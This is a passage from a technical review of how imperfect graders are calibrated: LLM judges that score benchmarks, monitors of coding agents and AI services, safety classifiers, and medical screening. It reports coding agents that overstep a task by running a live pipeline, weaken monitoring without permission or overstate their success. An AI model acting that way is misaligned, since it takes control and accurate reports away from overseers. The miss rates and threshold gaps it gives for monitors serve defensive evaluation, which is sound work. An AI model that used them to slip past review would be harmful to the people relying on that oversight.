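There is little direct evidence on verifiers that abstain. The closest result comes from training without an answer key, where the model's most common answer serves as the key. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second check on each vote was right in only 25–39% of the cases it accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that giving the accepted votes more weight improved on plain voting in all 15 comparisons, while discarding the other votes did harm. If confidence estimates are unreliable, using them to weight answers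 may work better than using them to discard answers.

Getting true labels for some problems may also be better than dropping them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), another study in the review, used true labels for 20% of the problems in a training set. This prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Random checks, like those in Texas, are still useful for catching confident false passes. Checking 20 randomly chosen passes every so often takes little work, and if a fifth of the passes had become false, the check would find at least one of them about 99% of the time.

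## Graders that produce benchmark scores

A judge can also mark a model's answers to a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and the share that pass is published as the model's score. Nobody acts on any single verdict, and a wrong one doesn't change what the model writes next, as it can when verdicts serve as rewards. Only the score matters, and a false pass raises it by as much as a false fail lowers it. A judge with very few false passes can therefore still produce a badly wrong score if it has many false fails.

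Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, a true accuracy of 60%. Three judges mark the answers.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 99% | 480 | 4 | 48.4% |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 540 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Careless | 80% | 70% | 480 | 120 | 60.0% |

The strict judge passes only 4 wrong answers but fails 120 right ones, so its score is 11.6 points too low. The balanced judge passes 40 wrong answers, but its score is off by only 2 points. The careless judge makes 240 mistakes, nearly twice as many as the strict one, yet its score is exactly right because its false passes and false fails happen to cancel. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the careless judge would give a score of 40%.

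A developer can create a strict judge by accident, for example by telling it to pass an answer only when it is certain.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the bias is easy to remove. The judge passes some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

reported score = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

Solving for accuracy gives:

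accuracy = (reported score + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

This is (0.484 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.474 ÷ 0.79 = 60% for the strict judge and 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 60% for the balanced judge.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is J, which also determines how fast a model learns in training when the grader's errors are random. If J is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction can recover the model's accuracy.

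J also shrinks the measured differences between models. If two models are really 10 points apart, their scores from the strict judge differ by 7.9 points. The models stay in the same order as long as the judge has the same error rates for both.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

In practice somebody has to measure the two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does this with a calibration set of human-marked answers. Both rates are then estimates, so the interval around the corrected score has to allow for three sources of chance error:

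variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − a)² × spec(1 − spec)/w + a² × sens(1 − sens)/c] ÷ J²

Here r is the reported score on n answers, a is the corrected accuracy, and c and w are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. The published version also adds a few imaginary observations to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

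Suppose people mark 200 further answers, 120 right and 80 wrong. The corrected score then has a margin of about 6.8 points either way with the strict judge and 6.5 with the balanced one. The two judges are almost equally useful after correction because they have almost the same J. But the 200 human marks alone give a margin of 6.8 points, so the developer would have gained almost nothing from the 1,000 automated verdicts.

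Judging more answers costs little and reduces the balanced judge's margin, which falls to 5.2 points with an unlimited number. The paper shows that even then, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can improve on using human marks alone only if both rates are above about 85%. If both are 90%, it does so when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

The researchers tested seven recent judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. None was accurate enough to beat using the human votes directly, although stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

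A better division of the labelling can narrow the interval. For the strict judge, about two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because the judge makes most of its mistakes on right answers. The paper's rule is:

w ÷ c ≈ (1/r − 1) × √(false-pass rate ÷ false-fail rate)

This would put about 161 of the 200 labels on right answers and 39 on wrong ones, and reduce the margin from 6.8 to 6.3 points. The developer first labels a small pilot set, say ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates for the rule.

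Nobody knows which answers are right until a person has marked them. Choosing only answers that the judge passed would produce more right ones, but it would overstate the judge's sensitivity, because the sample would leave out right answers that the judge failed.

### What the correction achieves

In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy levels where the judge's errors canceled out.

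On Chatbot Arena, the researchers estimated how often each of six older models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and some models were only about 6 points apart.

A less biased score can also give a worse ranking. The table shows how often three other judges put the six models in exactly the right order.

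| Judge and share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were biased but mostly in the right order. Correcting them with few labels added enough noise to disrupt that order, but the correction helped when there were four times as many labels.

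In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prefer a different method, prediction-powered inference. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts that from the reported score. A refined version, PPI++, relies more on the human marks when the judge is weak. On newer Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, the PPI++ 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were practically useless at 76–96 points wide.

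The judges in that test were poor, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46. Each calibration set had 41 to 49 votes, which would give an interval of roughly 24–26 points without a judge. PPI++ therefore kept the weak judges from harming the estimate, but they don't seem to have improved it.

One clear advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the labelled answers don't need to have the same accuracy as the answers being scored. Suppose half the answers in the balanced judge's calibration set are right. The judge's errors cancel on that set, so prediction-powered inference estimates zero bias and keeps the reported 58%, while Rogan-Gladen still recovers 60%. A developer could therefore hope to label one set of answers and reuse the judge's error rates for every new model.

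### When the error rates differ between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) mainly criticizes that reuse, which works only if the judge marks every model's answers equally well. Otherwise, the mismatch biases the comparison, and dividing by J increases the bias.

Fiedler had judges mark the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final choice. On biology, the judge Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. The table shows how this affected the scores. Its estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match exactly.

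| Biology, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake. Its 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have thought the wrong answer was well established. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty but widened the interval to between −64 and +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 9 to 20 points did not contain the true value.

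Qwen's corrected score was 14 points too low even when the correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's own answers. Given those rates and Qwen's true accuracy, the judge should have passed about 88% of the test answers, but it passed 82.6%. The correction divides this difference of about 5 points by J, which was 0.38, and that produces the 14-point error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with a confidence interval, before trusting a shared correction. This check clearly reveals the problem on biology but not on maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction for maths still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were really 0.3 points apart. The check also requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

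A scorer's error rates can also differ when the same models answer under different prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt, though that spread could be partly chance, with only 48 responses per prompt. A larger check, on 300 matched cases, gives stronger evidence by comparing the scorer's marks with reference marks from another language model. By the scorer's marks, expressing certainty in the prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points. By the reference marks, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Because both sets of marks are automated, the check shows that the two graders disagree about the effect, but not which one is right.

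### Too few labels

The correction is unstable in small samples because it divides by an estimate. If a developer measures the strict judge's sensitivity on only 20 right answers, the judge could easily pass 14 or 18 of them instead of the expected 16. The corrected score would be 69% with 14 passes and 53% with 18.

The formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in the catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. This happens whenever the judge's rate of "yes" verdicts is lower than its estimated false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, but this doesn't make them less uncertain.

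No number of labels helps if the judge never flags a defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and the estimate was still zero or less after correction.

### What abstention does to an average

Abstaining removes the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but it also removes a non-random set of answers from the benchmark, so it may not improve the score.

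Suppose a judge grades 700 of the 1,000 answers, all correctly, and withholds a verdict on the other 300. If 490 of the graded answers and 110 of the ungraded ones are right, the pass rate among the graded answers is 70%, ten points above the true accuracy of 60%. Counting the ungraded answers as fails gives 49%, and counting them as passes gives 79%. The Rogan-Gladen correction leaves the 70% unchanged because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 100% on the graded answers.

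Dropping items the judge is unsure about often raises the benchmark score, because questions that are hard to grade tend to be hard to answer. It could also lower the score if the judge is unsure about correct answers written in an unusual form.

Excluding ungraded answers also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also gets 600 answers right but writes less clearly, so the judge grades only 500 of its answers, 400 of which are right. It scores 80% and appears to beat the first model by ten points because the judge left more of its doubtful answers ungraded.

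Real judges withhold scores unevenly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges of answers about images reply "N/A", and two of them did so for nearly half of one type of item. Unplanned gaps can also follow a pattern. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), missing scores were concentrated in particular judges and measures and, for one judge, in longer prompts. An average over the complete cases describes only the responses that every judge could score.

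The remedy is to have people mark the withheld answers, or a random sample of them, and to give the sample its proper weight:

score = coverage × accuracy on graded answers + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on withheld answers

If people mark 60 of the 300 withheld answers, each marked answer represents five of them. If 22 of the 60 are right (36.7%), the score is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 36.7% = 60%.

People also need to check a sample of the answers the judge graded, because real judges make confident mistakes. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that weights each human correction by the inverse of the chance that a person would mark that answer. If people mark one graded answer in ten, each error they find counts as ten. Every answer must have some chance of being selected, or the estimate can't account for errors in its grade.

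Leaving out the weights can make the judge look much worse than it is. Crayton checked the same scorer on a balanced sample and on one that deliberately included many difficult cases. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 on the balanced sample and 0.67 on the difficult one. A developer whose only human labels come from withheld answers has a sample like the difficult one, and its error rates would distort a correction to the whole benchmark.

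With the right weights, a judge's uncertainty can make human labelling more efficient. Suppose a judge grades 700 of 1,000 answers, gets 35 of those verdicts wrong, and withholds a verdict on the other 300. People have time to mark 200 answers. If they choose the 200 at random and ignore the judge, they can estimate the model's accuracy on the 1,000 questions to within about 6.1 percentage points. If they mark 100 graded and 100 withheld answers, and use the judge's verdicts for the remaining graded answers, they can estimate it to within about 3.7 points.

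## Flagging rare failures in coding agents and AI services

A monitor is a grader that watches a stream of mostly harmless activity, such as coding agents' work or users' questions to a chatbot, and flags the few items that look harmful. Its errors don't cancel out the way false passes and false fails can in a benchmark score. Each false positive is a false alarm that stops an agent, blocks a user's request or takes up a reviewer's time, and each miss lets harm through.

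### Review capacity sets the false-alarm rate

Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a day and its reviewers can read 250 of them. If one session in a thousand has a real problem and the monitor catches 60% of those, it flags 30 real problems a day. That leaves reviewers time for 220 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.44%.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends starting from this kind of limit, following Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who let people audit only 2% of an agent's sessions. The developer runs the monitor on sessions known to be harmless and sets the alarm threshold so that only the permitted share of them would trigger it. This works no matter how rare misuse is. But the share of alarms that are real and the F1 score both depend on the base rate. Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic, so a good F1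 score on a benchmark is weak evidence that a monitor will work well in use.

The figure to report is sensitivity at the chosen false-alarm rate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, gives it for one detector at four review budgets:

| Review budget | Fraud caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

It would be true to say that the system "catches 69% of fraud", but at 50,000 sessions a day it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% did not catch any more cases.

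As with certified error rates, a small sample without errors is only weak evidence that errors are rare. One of the benchmark's checks raised no alarms on 80 legitimate items, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence.

Tied scores can also make a strict limit on false positives impossible to meet, just as they limited the thresholds for self-consistency. *Agentic Commerce Bench* aimed to block no more than 1% of clean sessions, but the detector blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three runs. Too many clean sessions shared the top score, and the only stricter threshold would have blocked nothing.

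The false-alarm budget also needs a unit, such as tool calls or sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to catch an agent about to leak information. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per tool call (a single action, such as running a command), about 69% of sessions would contain at least one flag if flags were independent, as expected for about 23 calls per session. The actual share was 59%, because flags tend to cluster in the same sessions. The 5% rate describes the workload well if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. But if each flag halts the session, the monitor stops more than half of all sessions, so the developer needs to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per session.

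### Sixteen models score coding sessions

Many monitors give a severity score rather than a yes or no. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors of this kind in July 2026. Apollo Research is a British AI safety company that also sells monitors.

The researchers took real coding sessions, some from their own work and some from SWE-chat, a public collection. A language model inserted a failure of a chosen severity into each one, such as a password written into a source file or a deletion that the user hadn't authorised. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, which left 2,904. Each judge received the whole session and a rubric for the kind of failure to look for, one of five, but no information about what the researchers had inserted or where. It gave a score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic,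 irreversible harm to the organisation).

Severity scores let the user choose the threshold for review. A bank might review everything scored 5 or higher, while someone building a personal website might review only what scores 8 or higher.

The researchers compared each judge's scores with reference scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the judge puts sessions in the right order, which Apollo Research treats as relative calibration. Without ties, it is:

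ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of sessions. A perfect order gives 1 and a random one averages 0. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score, which makes it a test of absolute calibration. The two can disagree, as with these invented scores:

| Session | Reference | Lenient judge | Erratic judge |
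|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A reviewer who can read only the worst three sessions should use the lenient judge, because the erratic one would include session 2 instead of session 3. But if every score of 7 or more triggers an alert, the lenient judge raises none, while the erratic one correctly flags sessions 4 and 5. Ranking therefore matters for a team that reads the worst 50 sessions each week, while a team that alerts at a fixed score needs absolute calibration.

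Both measures are averages over the whole scale, which limits their use for either job. A judge could rank 2,900 sessions well overall and still rank the top 50 badly. Like ECE, MAE ignores the direction of errors, so it can't show whether a judge will send reviewers too many alerts or too few. It also counts consistent errors that changing the threshold would correct. For example, lowering the alert threshold from 7 to 5 would make the lenient judge's alerts perfect.

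Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 5 was close behind at about 40% of the cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as close to the reference scores as Opus 4.8 but ranked sessions slightly less well. Although GPT-5.5 was one of the best judges, its scores were off by an average of 0.90 points (MAE).

### One threshold, different alert rates

Among the judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models lower ones. In one session, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests. The agent also ran a full production pipeline, which incurred costs and changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse.

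| Judge | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| Reference score | 8 |

Six of these seven judges would have flagged the session with an alert threshold of 5, three with a threshold of 7, and none with a threshold of 8. The judges mostly agreed about what had happened. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the agent had overstepped but called the effects trivial, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors.

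A one-point difference between judges can change the workload a lot. Suppose one judge gives 7 or more to 0.5% of harmless sessions and exactly 6 to another 1.5%. A second judge that scores everything one point higher would flag 2% at the same threshold. For the company with 50,000 sessions a day, that is 1,000 false alarms instead of 250, even though both judges rank the sessions identically.

A deployer should therefore measure each judge's false-alarm rate to choose its threshold, and measure again whenever the model changes. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would have raised the pipeline session's score from 2 to 5.

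Those thresholds can't come from the study, because it doesn't show how often each judge would raise a false alarm in ordinary work. Its mix of severities reflects what the researchers chose to insert. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, judges looked for naturally occurring problems and found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. Each judge in the Apollo study checked for only one kind of failure. A deployer who checks every session for all five kinds, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% each, could have false alarms on up to 2.5% of sessions.

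### Averaging judges from different developers

Apollo Research found that averaging the scores of different models improved both measures, and consistently did more than running one model several times. This is because a judge's error has a steady part, its bias, and a random part that changes from run to run. Averaging repeated runs shrinks the random part but doesn't change the bias, so a judge that scores 1.5 points too low on average will still do so after ten runs. Averaging its scores with those of a judge that is 0.5 points too high cuts the bias to 0.5 points too low. The strongest models gained little from repetition because their scores hardly varied between runs.

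Different models help less if they make the same mistakes. For two judges whose errors vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r:

variance of the average's error = (1 + r) ÷ 2 × variance of one judge's error

Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some pairs of Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Adding a second judge reduces the typical size of the varying error by only 6% when the correlation is 0.78, compared with 19% when it is 0.3. The Gemini models' errors were not so highly correlated with each other, but all the best ensembles still combined models from different developers.

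The gains were modest for the best combinations. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an MAE of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered the MAE to 0.82. The researchers chose and scored these combinations on the same sessions, so the true gains are probably smaller. Cheap models may benefit more, because two of them together often beat a single run of an expensive one.

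Averaging also can't correct an error that all the judges share. For the widest coverage, Apollo Research recommends the trio of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On the pipeline session they gave 6, 7 and 5, an average of 6, when the reference score was 8. Averaging does help with alert budgets, because three whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can average to 28 different values instead of 10, which gives the deployer more thresholds to choose from.

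These results all depend on the reference scores, which also came from language models. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each session, knowing which failure the researchers had inserted. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. That is reassuring, but a judge can still do well by sharing the reference models' biases. The rank correlation between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than any judge's with the reference. They may share a mistake, or both may be right where the reference is wrong. In a later study of monitoring prompts, Apollo Research warned that the same circularity could make its rubric look more useful than it is, because the rubric had helped produce the reference scores.

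There is also the least evidence on the most severe failures, where alerts matter most. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had a reference score of 10, because catastrophes are hard to insert plausibly. If a judge flagged 41 of those 45, its true sensitivity to such sessions could be from about 79% to 96%.

### A safety classifier on live traffic

Some monitors block requests automatically, so their use is limited by how many users they wrongly refuse rather than by how many alerts people can read. For example, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate their training data.

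The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers set limits on false alarms, then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most harmful requests within those limits. One limit capped the increase in false alarms at 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

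Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four newer systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the first two, and the second stage of the third, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Live queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
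| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first two systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as many live queries as the other. A threshold set on public conversations therefore needs to be checked on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues checked the last system on a month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without acting on its flags. The 0.050% includes both correct and incorrect flags, so wrongful refusals would make up at most that share of queries, or 500 a day on a million daily queries.

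The paper contrasts this with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look bigger than it does in the table. The 2025 figure was a share of conversations, which can contain many queries, and its classifier had a different constitution. In the table, the last system refuses slightly more queries than the two before it. On refusals and cost alone, its advantage is costing about an eighth as much as the next cheapest system.

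### The case against a very low false-alarm rate

Developers notice false alarms more easily than missed failures because blocked users complain. Someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it, and a company may not find out for months that an agent has copied its customer data to a public site. A developer who mostly hears about false alarms will be tempted to keep lowering their rate, even if each cut lets more harm through. Some of that harm can't be undone, whereas a wrongly blocked user can usually try again.

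*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests judges that check a security-testing agent's actions before they run, also considers the consequences of each kind of error. A miss lets the agent attack a system it had no permission to touch, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a person. The paper therefore recommends two settings instead of the one with the best F1. One keeps sensitivity high at low cost, and the other raises sensitivity as far as possible without making too large a share of the alarms false.

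Anthropic went much further when it released its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that most were legitimate, because misuse could be catastrophic. Chow's rule can justify this. If a needless block costs £1 and a catastrophe costs £10 million, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above one in ten million. Nobody could check whether a grader's confidence is calibrated at that level, so blocking a whole subject may be more sensible than relying on a threshold.

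A false alarm on Fable 5 disrupts the user less than a refusal would, because the system passes the blocked question to Opus 5, a less capable model. Opus 5 has its own checks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they cover everything the model reads, so a web page or file can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity before or after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better distinguishing the requests it should flag from those it shouldn't, and how much came from accepting more risk.

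More alarms also help only if reviewers respond to them correctly. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which researchers had swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people guarding their own data may do better, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. But the fall during a session suggests that reviewers may become less careful as alerts pile up. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures flagged to them, a monitor that flags 95% of failures stops 47.5%, while one that flags 80% to reviewers who recognise 90% stops 72%.

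### Two-stage review

A developer can reduce this conflict with two graders in sequence. A cheap, sensitive one checks everything and flags anything suspicious, and a slower, more precise one reviews only the flagged items. Unlike the cascades with guarantees described earlier, the first grader here doesn't need to be right about the items it flags. Two formulas describe the pair:

sensitivity = first grader's sensitivity × share of caught failures that the second confirms

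false-alarm rate = first grader's false-alarm rate × share of its false alarms that the second confirms

The second grader can only remove alarms, so the pair can't catch more failures than the first grader does alone. The first grader therefore has to be the sensitive one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both stages of a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. Both stages use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first answers yes or no immediately and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second reasons in writing before it decides.

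| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also clears about a tenth of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Two-stage review therefore greatly improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed actions but doesn't eliminate it. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't recommend the system as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

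At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. The system can tolerate this because a block doesn't end the session. The agent gets the reason for the block and tries a safer approach. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

The compute savings depend mostly on the first stage, since it runs on every query. In the third of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per query as the second, but the second saw only 10% of the traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total. Replacing it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations of the model it protects, eliminated almost all of that compute. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage,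 and the system refused about one in 110 of those queries.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes the same design for severity scores. Fixed rules settle 55% of a coding agent's actions, a cheap model passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger one, and the stronger model blocks those it scores at 6 or above. In the company's own tests, the system caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none from 1 to 3. Those two rates leave out severities 4 to 7, which include the threshold and where most of the difficult decisions would fall.

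In two-stage review, the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears are also a good place to look for missed harm. In Anthropic's figures, they account for 10.4 of the 17 percentage points of misses but only about 8% of ordinary actions. A random check of this group would therefore find missed failures roughly 18 times as often as a check of the same size among actions that the first stage let through. The estimate rests on the same 52 cases. A deployer would still need to check some of the actions that the first stage let through, because no later stage reviews them.

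## Retinal and breast screening

In medical screening, as in monitoring, a grader looks for an uncommon condition among mostly healthy cases. Medicine also has the longest record of graders that decide some cases alone and refer the rest to a person. A "yes" here means a scan shows signs of disease, so a false positive is a false alarm.

Missing disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads to a further examination, which normally corrects it, but a patient whose disease is missed is reassured and may not come back until it is harder to treat. The relative harm of the two errors sets the threshold, as it does when blocking dangerous questions to a chatbot. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the grader should flag anyone with a chance of disease above about 2%.

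A grader that raises many false alarms can still save a lot of work. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*, a review, describes an early system with a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of only 59.4%. Its developers expected it to halve the experts' workload. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, such a system clears about 475 of the 800 healthy patients and misses about 6 of the 200 with the disease, leaving about 520 for experts to examine.

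False alarms cause harm and cost money. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimates that German breast screening without AI recalls 38 of every 1,000 women for more tests and finds cancer in about 6 of them. The other 32 face anxiety, further scans and sometimes a biopsy. If errors were independent, a healthy woman screened ten times at that rate would have about a 28% chance of at least one false alarm.

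### An autonomous grader for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is easiest to treat early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The IDx-DR system grades retinal photographs in a primary care office without a specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

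One part of the system checks whether the photographs are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. Another checks for signs such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and determines whether the patient has more than mild disease. If the first part rejects the photographs, the operator can make up to three attempts, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. The system gives no grade only if all these attempts fail.

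The system therefore abstains because of poor image quality rather than diagnostic uncertainty, and it still grades a borderline case if the photograph is sharp.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Its manufacturer paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and three experts at a reading centre graded these without seeing the system's results.

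Among the 819 patients with both a system result and an expert grade, the system flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% are corrected figures, because the trial deliberately recruited some high-risk patients. The system could grade 96.1% of the patients who had an expert grade.

Most of the 25 misses were not urgent. The experts who read the photographs judged that 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the system flagged 37 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

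Later systems have aimed at the same task. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, a review, gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, the second autonomous system that the FDA authorised. In the newest large comparison, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a third system, AEYE-DS, against expert readers in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the system's maker. Most of the evidence in this field concerns diagnostic accuracy, not whether patients keep their sight, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out.

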